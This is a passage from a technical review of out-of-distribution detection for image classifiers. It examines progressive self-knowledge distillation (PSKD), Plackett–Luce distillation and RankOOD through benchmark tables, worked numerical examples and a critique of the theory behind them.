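At an outlier weight of 0.5, distillation raised accuracy but made detection worse on both datasets, probably because the distillation term keeps the student close to the original network, which was poor at detection. At a weight of 5, distillation raised accuracy on both datasets and lowered FPR95 on CIFAR-10, but left FPR95 almost unchanged on CIFAR-100. Its main benefit is a better trade-off between accuracy and detection. With distillation and an outlier weight of 2, the network was more accurate and better at detection than with ordinary outlier exposure at 0.5. These results are good evidence that distillation protects accuracy while training on outliers improves detection,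 but they give little reason to expect self-distillation alone to improve detection.

Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty*, left the classifier alone and distilled a second network from it, whose only job is to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The method works in four steps:

1. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels in 1,000 small steps, each of which makes the classifier more confident in a chosen label. It also keeps the picture realistic, using either real training images or general rules about how images look.
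2. It saves the picture at every step, which gives a series running from noise to something like a familiar image.
3. It mixes the classifier's prediction for each picture with equal probabilities for all classes. The prediction's weight is $(t/1000)^{10}$ at step $t$, so it counts for 0.1% halfway through and 35% at step 900.
4. It trains the second network to match these mixtures and uses that network's largest probability as the detection score.

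The mixing is necessary because the classifier can become very confident after only a few steps, while the picture is still mostly noise. Zhao and colleagues give a proof that the weighting helps, but they reverse the two weights in it, so it provides little support for the method.

Without access to the training images, the second network had an average AUROC of 93.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90.7% for MSP and 92.6% for the best competing method. On CIFAR-100 it averaged 83.1%, compared with 79.7% for MSP and 81.2% for the best competing method. Most of the improvement over MSP on CIFAR-10 came from far-OOD images. AUROC rose from 89.9% to 96.5% on textures but only from 87.2% to 88.2% on CIFAR-100 photographs. The detector learns about unfamiliar images from pictures that begin as noise, so it has few examples that resemble real objects such as a fox. On SSB-hard, one of the near-OOD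 sets for ImageNet, the version that used real training images scored 68.8%, below MSP's 72.1%. The original classifier keeps its accuracy because its weights do not change, but the system has to run a second network on every image.

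## Progressive self-knowledge distillation for detection

Making a trained classifier forget its atypical samples can improve detection, but it can also greatly reduce accuracy. The method in *Unleashing Mask* cut ID accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about ten points. PSKD, which Yang and Xu presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, aims to improve detection without that loss. The network still learns from every training image, including atypical ones, but an earlier version of the same network helps to set the targets. A fox-coloured dog is still labelled a dog, but the network is no longer trained to give that label full confidence.

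### How the method works

The abstract and lay summary by Yang and Xu describe roughly this procedure:

1. Train the classifier on labelled pictures in the ordinary way, and keep earlier versions of it.
2. Test those versions on pseudo-outliers, which are artificial stand-ins for unfamiliar images.
3. Use the results to pick one version as the self-teacher.
4. Train the current network to match the teacher's features and outputs while it goes on learning the labels.
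5. Choose again as training proceeds, so that the teacher can change.

Step 5 is an inference from the words "adaptively" and "progressive". The two summaries leave out much of what is needed to rebuild the method: how to make the pseudo-outliers, what measure to use to choose between versions, which layers' features the student copies, and how much weight each part of the loss gets. They also report no ablations, which are tests that remove one part at a time, so they don't show which parts matter.

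Going back to an earlier version makes sense if detection peaks partway through training. Suppose it peaks at epoch 60 of 100. At that point the network gives an ordinary dog photograph a 95% probability of being a dog, and the fox-coloured dog only 40%. By epoch 89 it has memorised the odd picture, and the figures are 99% and 90%. The table shows the target for "dog" in the next epoch if the label and the teacher each count for half. (The equal weights are for illustration, and PSKD's may differ.)

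| Source of the target | Ordinary dog | Fox-coloured dog |
|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 100% | 100% |
| Label and the network from epoch 89 | 99.5% | 95% |
| Label and the network from epoch 60 | 97.5% | 70% |

The current network gives the fox-coloured dog a 90% probability of being a dog. Training on the label alone would raise that probability, and the target from epoch 89 would raise it less. The target from epoch 60 lowers it towards 70%. That target barely changes the probability for the ordinary dog, and "dog" remains the most probable class for both pictures. The forgetting method sets a target only for the average loss over all the training pictures, not for each picture.

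The middle row describes PS-KD, in which Kim and colleagues always use the previous epoch's network as the teacher. The teacher therefore memorises the odd pictures one epoch later than the student. Until detection peaks, the latest network is usually the best so far, so PS-KD and PSKD would choose much the same teacher. After the peak, PSKD can keep using the older network.

Copying the teacher's features as well as its outputs could matter for detectors that use the features directly, such as nearest neighbours. Features can change in many directions without changing any logit, and only matching the features constrains these changes. The older features may not be better for detection, and a test on the outputs alone would not show whether they are.

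### Results in the November 2026 tables

Yang and Xu report that PSKD improves both accuracy on familiar images and detection of unfamiliar ones, but neither of their summaries includes numerical results. Denipitiyage and colleagues give numerical results for PSKD on its own in tables that compare 38 methods on OpenOOD's CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 tests.

They do not state whether they trained PSKD themselves or copied its results, but copying seems more likely. They explain where the standard networks came from and how they trained RankOOD, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, but they do not describe training PSKD and they omit it from their table of training times. They also appear to have used older figures in the large tables even where they had new ones. RankOOD's near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 80.7% in those tables but 78.9% in the comparison for which they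 retrained it. If the PSKD rows come from Yang and Xu's paper, they are copies of the inventors' own results, and the training recipe may differ from that of the other rows.

Each cell below gives ID accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in percent. Denipitiyage and colleagues trained the networks in the last two rows by plain self-distillation, in which the teacher is an already trained network of the same design.

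| Training and score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, MSP | 95.1 / 88.0 / 90.7 | 77.3 / 80.3 / 77.8 | 86.4 / 83.3 / 90.1 |
| Standard, energy | 95.1 / 87.6 / 91.2 | 77.3 / 80.9 / 79.8 | 86.4 / 82.5 / 90.9 |
| Standard, GEN | 95.1 / 88.2 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 81.3 / 79.7 | 86.4 / 83.7 / 91.4 |
| Standard, nearest neighbour | 95.1 / 90.6 / 93.0 | 77.3 / 80.2 / 82.4 | 86.4 / 81.6 / 93.2 |
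| PSKD, score not stated | 95.1 / 91.7 / 94.6 | 77.4 / 81.5 / 82.4 | 86.8 / 82.8 / 91.4 |
| Plain self-distillation, LogitGap | 94.9 / 91.7 / 94.6 | 77.5 / 81.2 / 80.4 | 86.6 / 83.9 / 92.0 |
| Plain self-distillation, energy | 94.9 / 91.7 / 94.6 | 77.5 / 81.1 / 82.0 | 86.6 / 82.9 / 92.7 |

PSKD is more accurate than the standard network on all three datasets, which supports the method's main promise. The only other training method in the tables that is more accurate on all three is CRAFT, which fine-tunes a trained network using that network's ranking of the classes. PSKD's gains are small, at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points, and the one on CIFAR-10 is well within the variation between runs. But PSKD only has to maintain accuracy to avoid the loss that forgetting caused. The tables do not include the forgetting method, so the two cannot be compared directly on the same network.

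Protecting accuracy is a common use of distillation in this field. *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (2024), for example, trains on artificial outliers and adds a distillation module to stop the classifier from getting worse at its original task.

PSKD's detection results are more mixed. Averaged over the three datasets, it ranks fourth of the 38 methods on near-OOD AUROC (85.3%) and sixth on far-OOD AUROC (89.5%). Its near-OOD rank could easily change, because the methods in third to sixth place are within 0.2 points of one another. The nearest-neighbour score on a standard network also averages 89.5% on far-OOD images, without any retraining.

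PSKD ranks somewhat lower on FPR95, placing seventh on near-OOD images (47.9%) and eighth on far-OOD images (34.6%). Most of the tables' rows come from OpenOOD 1.5, so FPR95 here follows that benchmark's definition, the share of ID images wrongly flagged as OOD.

PSKD's average gains also depend heavily on CIFAR-10, where it raises near-OOD AUROC by 3.7 points over MSP and cuts the false-alarm rate from 48.2% to 31.7%. On CIFAR-100, the AUROC gain is 1.2 points and the false-alarm rate stays at 54.8%. On ImageNet-200, PSKD does slightly worse than MSP on near-OOD images by both measures, and ten methods have a higher AUROC.

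That last result may be due to the detection score. The appendix to the November paper attributes all the per-dataset results to LogitGap. That can't be right for rows such as MSP and energy, which are scores themselves, so it is unclear which score the PSKD row uses. Energy does worse than MSP on these images even with a standard network. If the PSKD row uses energy, it should be compared with the energy row, and PSKD then gains 0.3 points on near-OOD images and 0.5 on far-OOD ones. If it uses MSP, the training made near-OOD detection slightly worse.

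### Which unfamiliar images it catches

On CIFAR-100, PSKD beats the best simple output scores mainly on digit images. The table gives AUROC in percent for each out-of-distribution dataset.

| Unfamiliar images | Standard network, GEN | PSKD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 83.3 | 83.7 |
| MNIST digits | 78.3 | 84.2 |
| SVHN house numbers | 81.4 | 86.2 |
| Textures | 78.7 | 78.6 |
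| Places365 scenes | 80.3 | 80.6 |

On the four sets without digits, PSKD is within half a point of GEN. It would therefore offer almost no benefit over GEN, which needs no retraining, to an operator whose unfamiliar images are ordinary photographs. The results on ImageNet-200 are similar, but the exception there is textures, where PSKD beats GEN by about 1.5 points. PSKD trails GEN by 0.7 to 0.9 points on each of the other four sets.

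The gains are broader on CIFAR-10, where PSKD improves on MSP, energy and GEN on all six test sets. The smallest of these 18 gains is 2.9 points, over energy on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, the hardest of the six test sets, PSKD reaches an AUROC of 90.6%, compared with 87.2% for GEN.

PSKD's results on CIFAR-100 also vary a lot between runs. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, its false-alarm rate has a standard deviation of 5.0 points, compared with 0.9 for MSP. The selection step might cause this if it picks a different teacher in each run. But three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation well.

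### Plain self-distillation does about as well

The last two rows of the first results table raise doubts about how much PSKD's extra components help. Plain self-distillation doesn't use pseudo-outliers, search through earlier versions or copy features, yet its near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 are within 0.1 points of PSKD's. With the energy score, it is 0.3 to 0.4 points behind PSKD on CIFAR-100, level on ImageNet-200's near-OOD images and 1.3 points ahead on the far-OOD ones.

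This counts against the reasoning behind the method. A finished teacher has had all of training to memorise atypical samples. If PSKD's gains came mainly from avoiding that memorisation, a student of the finished teacher should detect unfamiliar images less well than a student of an earlier one, but in these figures it mostly doesn't.

The two sets of results are hard to compare directly. They probably come from different teams, and Denipitiyage and colleagues chose their settings using OpenOOD's tuning images, which are real unfamiliar photographs, whereas PSKD is meant to work with only pseudo-outliers. Lee and Kang found that fitting a single constant on those images did no harm, so the advantage is probably small. A proper test would be to train one network design with each kind of teacher and score both students the same way.

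Yang and Xu also present PSKD as a plug-in that works alongside most existing methods. It changes the training but doesn't prescribe a detection score, so it is easy to combine with a post-hoc method. It is less certain that the gains add up. Denipitiyage and colleagues tested combinations with PL-KD, their own form of self-distillation. On CIFAR-10 it raised near-OOD AUROC by 4.4 points over ordinary training, but by only 0.4 points when added to LogitNorm and 0.2 when added to outlier exposure. PSKD's gains may well shrink similarly when the other method is already good.

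### Can pseudo-outliers stand in for real ones?

Researchers usually make pseudo-outliers by altering familiar images, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues treat them as a separate category from real OOD data. *TagFog* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) makes pseudo-outliers with jigsaws, cutting an image into tiles and shuffling the tiles. A dog photograph altered this way keeps the fur and colours but loses the dog's overall shape. PSKD may use a different method.

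Training on a jigsaw image of a dog may not help a network detect a fox, because the two look very different. *OODD* (2025) raises the same concern about training on real outliers, since the network may still be confident about unfamiliar images that differ a lot from them. In the baseline tables, outlier exposure gives a CIFAR-100 network an AUROC of 99.9% on Tiny ImageNet, which comes from the same source as its training outliers. On CIFAR-10, the same network reaches only 76.7%, below both MSP without any outliers (78.5%) and PSKD (79.2%).

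Judging by the abstract, though, PSKD does not train the network on its outliers. They only help to choose a teacher, so they need not resemble foxes as long as they give the same ranking of the saved versions as foxes would. Suppose the versions from epochs 40, 60 and 80 separate jigsaws from familiar photographs with AUROCs of 97%, 99% and 98%, and foxes with 78%, 82% and 79%. Jigsaws are far easier to detect, but epoch 60 scores highest on both. If the AUROCs for jigsaws were 95%, 97% and 99% instead, PSKD would choose epoch 80, which is a worse teacher for detecting foxes.

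The second case is a real risk because altered pictures carry traces of the alteration, such as the straight seams between tiles. A network can get steadily better at noticing seams while getting worse at noticing foxes. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained a network on noisy images, it similarly learned to recognise the noise and little else.

Choosing among a few saved versions leaves little room to overfit to the pseudo-outliers, as with Lee and Kang's single constant. But the choice matters more here because the selected teacher influences every weight in the student. If the versions hardly differ, the choice is mostly noise and the search doesn't help.

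Detection is most likely to suffer on near-OOD images, because crudely altering an image tends to produce something plainly strange. Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, argues that research has concentrated on relatively easy cases and neglected unfamiliar images that differ from the known classes only in fine detail. On CIFAR-100, PSKD improves detection of digits but hardly improves detection of photographs. This could mean that its pseudo-outliers were too easy, or simply that near-OOD images are hard for every method. Testing each saved version of the model on both pseudo-outliers and real near-OOD images would distinguish between these explanations.

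### Does an early teacher pass on its mistakes?

An earlier version of the network is usually less accurate. Suppose the teacher is wrong about the fox-coloured dog and gives it 80% cat, 15% dog and 5% horse. With equal weights for label and teacher, the target is 57.5% dog and 40% cat, so the student still learns the right answer. As long as the label has more than half of the weight, the right class gets the largest share whatever the teacher predicts.

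With less weight on the label, the student can learn the teacher's mistake. If the teacher counts for 80%, the target for the dog picture becomes 32% dog and 64% cat. Kim and colleagues let the teacher's weight rise to 80% by the end of training, but by then the teacher is the model from just one epoch earlier and is rarely wrong about a training picture. The same weight would be riskier with a teacher from halfway through training. PSKD's accuracy in the November tables suggests that the labels outweigh the teacher's mistakes often enough, at least on average.

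Copied features have no such built-in correction. If the early network's features placed the fox-coloured dog among the cats, training the student to match them pushes it towards the same mistake, and only the label term in the loss counteracts this.

A teacher can also be correct but underconfident, and this may be the more common problem for detection. The early network has low confidence on rare kinds of dog, so the student learns low confidence too and gives similar dogs in the test set lower detection scores. Accepting 95% of familiar images then requires a lower threshold, which lets in more foxes. This effect should be smaller with PSKD than with outright forgetting, because the label still pushes the student's confidence up, but softer targets cannot remove it completely.

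A network that acts as its own teacher can't pass on what it hasn't learned. *Mining In-distribution Attributes in Outliers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) compared a self-teacher with an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are pooled, in a method that also trains on real outliers. The ensemble did slightly better on CIFAR-10, with an FPR95 of 1.4% against 1.8% on one set of scenes and 1.7% against 2.0% on another. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs, and both methods score above 99% AUROC on these tests, which leaves little room for a difference to show. The proposed explanation, that several networks together pick up more features than one does, is still reasonable.

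*Beyond the Class Subspace* makes a related argument for using a separate teacher. Ordinary training on labels suppresses features that would reveal a change of domain, such as a move from one kind of image to another, and the paper uses the teacher to help restore them. An earlier version of the same network may have lost fewer of these features than the final one, but it learned from the same images and labels and was already losing them.

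### Memory and training time

Yang and Xu's abstract doesn't give the method's resource requirements, but it describes the method well enough to estimate storage roughly. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, which take up about 45 megabytes. Saving a copy after each of 100 epochs would therefore take about 4.5 gigabytes. Keeping only the best version so far would require one extra copy, provided the method never returns to a version it has rejected.

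Running the teacher on each training picture adds more overhead than storing it. A training step consists of a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as long, so an extra forward pass through the teacher adds roughly a third to training time. Testing each new version on 1,000 pseudo-outliers and 1,000 familiar images per epoch adds only a little over 1% when training on CIFAR's 50,000 pictures.

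Denipitiyage and colleagues measured times for plain self-distillation that fit this estimate on the small datasets. An epoch took 7.5 seconds instead of 6.0 on CIFAR-10 and 8.8 instead of 6.1 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200 it took 797 seconds instead of 253, but running the teacher is probably not the main reason for the increase, because a variant that uses one fixed target per class, and so should not need to run the teacher on every image, took 771 seconds.

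If PSKD fits into a single training run, it takes less time than plain self-distillation, which has to train a complete teacher first. At the CIFAR-10 speeds, training a teacher for 100 epochs and then a student for 100 takes about 22 minutes, while one run with a self-teacher would take about 12.5 minutes, plus a little for copying features and testing the saved versions. The teacher is no longer needed after training, so labelling and scoring a new picture takes one pass through one network, compared with two passes for UMAP, the version of forgetting that preserves accuracy.

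## Why self-distillation might improve detection

Plain self-distillation detects unfamiliar images about as well as PSKD, so avoiding memorisation is probably not the only reason self-distillation helps. Denipitiyage and colleagues propose another explanation based on how a network ranks the classes below its top prediction.

### The order of the other classes

An unfamiliar image can strongly resemble one known class but lack the features that class shares with similar classes. Suppose a classifier is trained on dogs, wolves, foxes and cars. Dogs and wolves both have fur, a muzzle and four legs, so for most dog photographs the network ranks wolf second and car last. A shaggy mop might have a texture that produces a high dog logit, but it has no muzzle or legs to raise the wolf logit. If wolf ranks below car, the label "dog" is suspect, even if the network assigns it a high probability.

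Some earlier detectors already used this pattern. The 2026 paper tries to prove that the pattern should exist and that self-distillation strengthens it.

### The assumptions

The proof starts from a simplified picture of a network's features. A familiar image of class $y$ has the features

$$\Phi(x) = t_y\,\mu_{\text{b}}^{(y)} + s_{yy}\,\mu_{\text{s}}^{(y)} + \sum_{j \neq y} s_{yj}\,\mu_{\text{g}}^{(y,j)} + \epsilon$$

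The first term is the background typical of the class, such as grass behind dogs. The second is a local feature that only this class has. The sum contains the features that the class shares with each of the other classes $j$, and $s_{yj}$ is large for closely related classes. The last term is random noise.

An unfamiliar image that resembles class $y$ has only a weakened copy of the local feature, plus noise:

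$$\Phi(\bar x) = \beta\, s_{yy}\,\mu_{\text{s}}^{(y)} + \epsilon, \qquad 0 < \beta < 1$$

The proof also assumes that all these features are orthogonal, that the classes are equally common, and that an unfamiliar image is equally likely to resemble any of them. The version here also assumes that each feature has the same strength in every image of a class and that the class means have equal length. An appendix drops these last two assumptions but relies on an approximation.

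The classifier is a single linear layer on top of fixed features. Training minimizes the squared error between its logits and targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights.

### What the two propositions establish

Proposition 3 gives the average logits for both kinds of image. With $K$ classes and noise variance $\sigma^2$, let $\tau = \sigma^2 + \lambda$, and let $G$ be the matrix of products between class means, divided by $\tau$. Then

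$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = F e_y, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(\bar x)] = b_y\,(I - F)\, e_y$$

where $F = (K I + G)^{-1} G$, $b_y = \beta s_{yy}^2/(K\tau)$, and $e_y$ picks out the column for class $y$.

The off-diagonal entries of $F$ are roughly proportional to $s_{yj}^2$, so an image of a real dog gets a positive wolf logit. The same entries have the opposite sign in $I - F$, so the dog-like unfamiliar image gets a negative wolf logit. On average, the order of its logits for the other classes is the reverse of a real dog's. This is because training makes the dog's local feature count as evidence against "wolf". The shared features outweigh that evidence in an image of a real dog, but the unfamiliar image lacks them.

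An example with three classes shows the reversal. Suppose dogs and wolves share a feature with $s^2 = 1$, and cars share no feature with either. Suppose also that every local feature has $s^2 = 2$, every class mean has a squared length of 4, $\tau = 1$ and $\beta = 0.9$.

| Image | Dog logit | Wolf logit | Car logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar dog | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar but dog-like | 0.26 | −0.04 | 0 |

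Proposition 4 covers self-distillation. A second layer trains to match the first layer's logits instead of the labels, with the same penalty on large weights. Its logits are a fixed mixture of the old ones:

$$f^{\text{sd}}(x) = \Gamma f(x), \qquad \Gamma = (1-\omega) I + \omega F, \qquad \omega = \lambda/\tau$$

Every class now receives a share of the top class's logit in proportion to its similarity to that class, so the wolf logit increases a little because of the dog logit. Familiar dogs have higher dog logits on average, so their wolf logits increase more.

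To measure the effect, the paper takes the gap between two logits and defines its separation $\delta$ as the difference between the familiar and unfamiliar averages, divided by the standard deviation. For the gap between two classes that are both below the top and differ in their similarity to it,

$$\frac{\delta_{\text{after}}}{\delta_{\text{before}}} \approx 1 + \frac{\omega}{1-\omega+\omega F_{yy}}\left(F_{yy} - \frac{b_y}{1+b_y}\right) > 1$$

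With $\omega = 0.5$, the separation of the wolf–car gap in the example grows by 12%.

### Where the theory falls short

Under the same proposition, self-distillation leaves the separation between the top class and any other class unchanged, to a first approximation. LogitGap, the paper's main detection score, is an average of those gaps, and in the three-class example its separation grows by only about 2%. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect better results from scores that use the order of the other classes, but it does not explain a large improvement with LogitGap.

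Even after self-distillation, LogitGap separates the two kinds of image in the example more than twice as well as the wolf–car gap does. Denipitiyage and colleagues acknowledge that noise can obscure the differences between the lower logits.

An illustration in the paper's appendix is meant to show why the order is still needed. It includes an unfamiliar image with the same top logit as a familiar one, so the two can be distinguished by the order but not by confidence scores. However, the average top logits can match only if $\beta$ is at least 1. The model requires $\beta$ to be below 1, so under the paper's assumptions unfamiliar images always have a lower top logit on average.

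The formula for $\Gamma$ also implies that the student's logits contain no information that its teacher's lacked. Multiplying the first network's logits by $\Gamma$ gives the student's logits without retraining. In a deep network, self-distillation can also change the features, which this model holds fixed, and any new information would have to come from that change.

The explanation is weakest for near-OOD images because its most important assumption is that unfamiliar images lack the shared features. That assumption is reasonable for a house number that happens to contain a dog-like curve, but much less reasonable for a fox shown to a network trained on dogs and wolves, not foxes. A fox has the fur, muzzle and legs that dogs and wolves share, so the network would probably rank wolf second, as it does for a dog.

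The propositions cover plain two-stage self-distillation, in which the teacher is fully trained first and the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. They don't apply directly to PSKD, which can change its teacher during training and also trains the student to match the teacher's features and the labels. Matching logits by squared error also corresponds to distillation at a very high temperature, whereas training runs often use low temperatures.

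### Why ordinary distillation teaches the order only weakly

If the order of the other classes is useful, ordinary distillation is an inefficient way to teach it. Denipitiyage and colleagues demonstrate this with a training picture of a dog that looks unusually like a fox. The teacher gives it these probabilities:

$$(\text{dog},\ \text{wolf},\ \text{fox},\ \text{car}) = (0.70,\ 0.08,\ 0.20,\ 0.02)$$

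Suppose a student also gives dog 0.70 but gives each of the other classes 0.10. It has learned nothing about which of those classes the picture resembles. Its distillation loss is 0.940, compared with 0.852 for a student that copies the teacher exactly.

The difference has two factors. Without the dog, the teacher's remaining probabilities rescale to (0.267, 0.667, 0.067), while the student's are one third each. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is 0.295 between these two. But the loss multiplies it by the total probability that the teacher gives to the wrong classes, which is 0.30:

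$$0.30 \times 0.295 = 0.089$$

The penalty shrinks as the teacher becomes more confident. If the teacher gave dog a probability of 0.99 and divided the remaining 0.01 in the same proportions, the penalty for a student that also gave dog 0.99 but split the rest evenly would be only 0.003. Trained classifiers are often that confident about their training images. Raising the temperature increases the penalty by moving probability to the wrong classes.

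### RankOOD and PL-KD

Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues (2025), in *RankOOD*, taught the order directly. Their method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier. For each class, count how often every other class comes second, third and so on among the correctly classified training images.
2. Choose the single ranking for each class that best agrees with those counts, without using any class twice.
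3. Train a new network on the labels and the rankings together.

The ranking loss treats a ranking as a series of choices. The network picks the first class from all of them, the second from those that remain, and so on. With $\pi(i)$ for the class in place $i$,

$$L_{\text{rank}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log \frac{e^{f_{\pi(i)}(x)}}{\sum_{j \geq i} e^{f_{\pi(j)}(x)}}$$

This is the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. Its first term is ordinary cross-entropy, and the later terms train the classifier to rank the other classes. *PLD* (2025), which uses the same model for general distillation, describes cross-entropy as a relaxed ranking loss that covers only the first choice, and says that combining it with distillation still emphasizes mostly the correct class.

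RankOOD gives every picture of a class the same target ranking. The ranking for dogs is dog, wolf, fox, car, which fits most dogs, but training also pushes wolf above fox for a dog that looks more like a fox. This may be why RankOOD's published in-distribution accuracy, 93.3% on CIFAR-10 and 75.3% on CIFAR-100, is about two points below that of the standard networks on each dataset.

For each picture, PL-KD (Plackett–Luce knowledge distillation), from the 2026 paper, uses the teacher's probabilities to draw a random ranking of the classes, in which more probable classes tend to come first. It then compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's repeatedly. The first comparison covers all the classes and is the ordinary distillation loss. Before each later comparison, the method removes the highest-ranked remaining class and rescales the other probabilities to sum to one.

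For the fox-like dog, the most likely ranking is dog, fox, wolf, car. In the first comparison, the student that divided probability evenly among fox, wolf and car has a penalty 0.089 higher than the perfect copy's. Removing dog adds the full 0.295, because the difference is no longer multiplied by 0.30. Removing fox as well adds 0.193, because the teacher then gives wolf 0.8 and car 0.2, while the student gives each 0.5. The total is 0.577 for this ranking and 0.543 when averaged over all 24 possible rankings, about six times the penalty under ordinary distillation.

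The paper works out the losses of four possible students for this picture. A lower loss means that training favours that student.

| Student's probabilities (dog, wolf, fox, car) | Cross-entropy | RankOOD | RankOOD, per picture | Self-distillation | PL-KD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as teacher (0.70, 0.08, 0.20, 0.02) | 0.357 | 1.774 | 0.985 | 0.852 | 2.010 |
| Typical dog order (0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.357 | 0.985 | 1.774 | 0.962 | 2.464 |
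| Even split (0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) | 0.357 | 2.148 | 2.148 | 0.940 | 2.552 |
| Overconfident (0.913, 0.012, 0.075, 0.001) | 0.091 | 2.091 | 0.309 | 1.082 | 2.510 |

Cross-entropy is the same for the first three students. RankOOD is lowest for the student with the typical dog order, which is wrong for this picture. The "per picture" version uses the ranking from the teacher's output for that picture. This corrects the order, but the loss keeps falling as the gaps between the classes widen, so it is lowest for the overconfident student. Self-distillation and PL-KD are both lowest for the exact copy, and PL-KD penalises the alternatives two to six times as heavily as self-distillation does.

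In practice, all these methods add a cross-entropy loss on the labels, and PL-KD samples only one ranking per image. The example shows what the losses favour, but not whether that helps a detector.

### The methods compared on the same network design

Denipitiyage and colleagues compared the five kinds of training on ResNet-18 networks, running each three times for 100 epochs. Each cell gives LogitGap's near-OOD FPR95 with its standard deviation, then ID accuracy, all in percent. FPR95 here almost certainly follows the OpenOOD 1.5 definition, which is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged as OOD.

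| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 61.3 ± 5.7 / 95.1 | 54.0 ± 1.0 / 77.2 | 55.2 ± 0.3 / 86.4 |
| RankOOD | 36.4 ± 4.0 / 94.1 | 59.5 ± 0.9 / 72.4 | 54.2 ± 0.2 / 84.7 |
| RankOOD, per picture | 35.5 ± 1.7 / 93.4 | 54.4 ± 0.5 / 77.4 | 52.9 ± 0.3 / 87.3 |
| Self-distillation | 31.3 ± 0.1 / 94.9 | 54.5 ± 1.0 / 77.5 | 54.2 ± 0.3 / 86.6 |
| PL-KD | 30.1 ± 0.5 / 94.7 | 53.1 ± 0.6 / 77.8 | 51.6 ± 0.3 / 87.5 |

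These figures come from the appendix. The main text gives 54.7% instead of 54.0% for cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, which would make self-distillation slightly better than cross-entropy there instead of slightly worse.

Self-distillation halves the false alarms on CIFAR-10 but barely changes them on the other two datasets. Near-OOD AUROC with LogitGap shows a similar pattern, with a gain of 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 and at most 0.1 on the others.

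Even the CIFAR-10 gain is smaller against a stronger baseline, because LogitGap works badly on the standard CIFAR-10 network. Without any retraining, MSP reaches 48.2% on the same network and nearest neighbours reach 34.0%. Self-distillation with LogitGap is less than three points better than nearest neighbours.

On CIFAR-10, self-distillation gains 30 points, and teaching the order more strongly with PL-KD adds only 1.2. On ImageNet-200, PL-KD improves on self-distillation by 2.6 points, which is well outside the variation between runs. This fits the theory fairly well, because a longer list of classes has more order to teach. But PL-KD has no advantage on far-OOD images on ImageNet-200, where its FPR95 is 29.1%, compared with 28.7% for self-distillation.

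### Does the order account for the gain?

RankOOD's own detection score allows a more direct test. The score is lower for an image when the classes are ranked in the wrong order for the predicted label. If self-distillation works by strengthening that order, it should improve detection more with this score than with LogitGap. The table gives near-OOD FPR95 for cross-entropy, then for self-distillation.

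| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogitGap | 61.3 → 31.3 | 54.0 → 54.5 | 55.2 → 54.2 |
| RankOOD's score | 59.1 → 47.6 | 60.4 → 58.3 | 56.8 → 59.7 |

The results match the prediction only on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, where self-distillation helps most, LogitGap gains almost three times as much as the order-based score. On ImageNet-200, the order-based score gets worse. These results are fairly strong evidence that something other than the order produces most of the CIFAR-10 gain.

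The test is imperfect because RankOOD's score also depends on the size of the logits, which it compares with reference levels for each class. It also weights each place in the ranking, and in 2025 Denipitiyage and colleagues fitted those weights on validation images that included unfamiliar ones. Lee and Kang found that fitting a linear rule with many weights this way can make a detector look better than it is.

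### An FPR95 of 100%

With MSP, the near-OOD FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 48.2% for cross-entropy, 33.7% for self-distillation and 100% for PL-KD. PL-KD does not fail completely despite its 100% FPR95, because its AUROC with MSP is 87.6%, almost the same as the 88.0% for cross-entropy.

The likely cause is rounding. After PL-KD, the top logit for a CIFAR-10 photograph is about 30, compared with 9 after cross-entropy. When the top logit exceeds every other logit by about 20, the usual floating-point format rounds the largest probability to exactly 1. If more than 5% of the unfamiliar images get a probability of exactly 1, a detector can detect 95% of them only by flagging every image, including the familiar ones.

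The temperatures probably explain why the logits grew. On CIFAR-10, PL-KD divides the student's logits by 9 during training but not the teacher's, so a student that matched its teacher perfectly would have gaps between logits nine times as large as the teacher's. The listed temperatures would double the gaps on CIFAR-100 and shrink them to 0.6 times their size on ImageNet-200. The MSP results follow the same pattern. PL-KD is slightly worse than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 (55.2% against 54.8%) and better on ImageNet-200 (52.2% against 54.8%).

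LogitGap is unaffected because multiplying every logit by the same positive number doesn't change how it ranks the images. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing MSP would very probably remove the problem. Without that step, a team that tested PL-KD only with MSP, the field's oldest score, would have rejected the method.

### How fair the comparison is

The researchers downloaded the cross-entropy networks from OpenOOD and trained all the others themselves, so a difference in the training recipe could be mistaken for an effect of distillation. The downloaded networks do not seem unusually poor, though, since Genç and colleagues' own cross-entropy networks had almost the same near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10. A recipe difference could still explain gains of a point or two, and self-distillation gains no more than that on the larger datasets.

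The distilled networks also had their settings tuned on OpenOOD's out-of-distribution images, while the cross-entropy networks did not. For PL-KD, the search covered two temperatures and the weight of the cross-entropy term. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the tuning images come from the same collection as the Tiny ImageNet test set, so any unfair advantage from this tuning should be largest on that test set.

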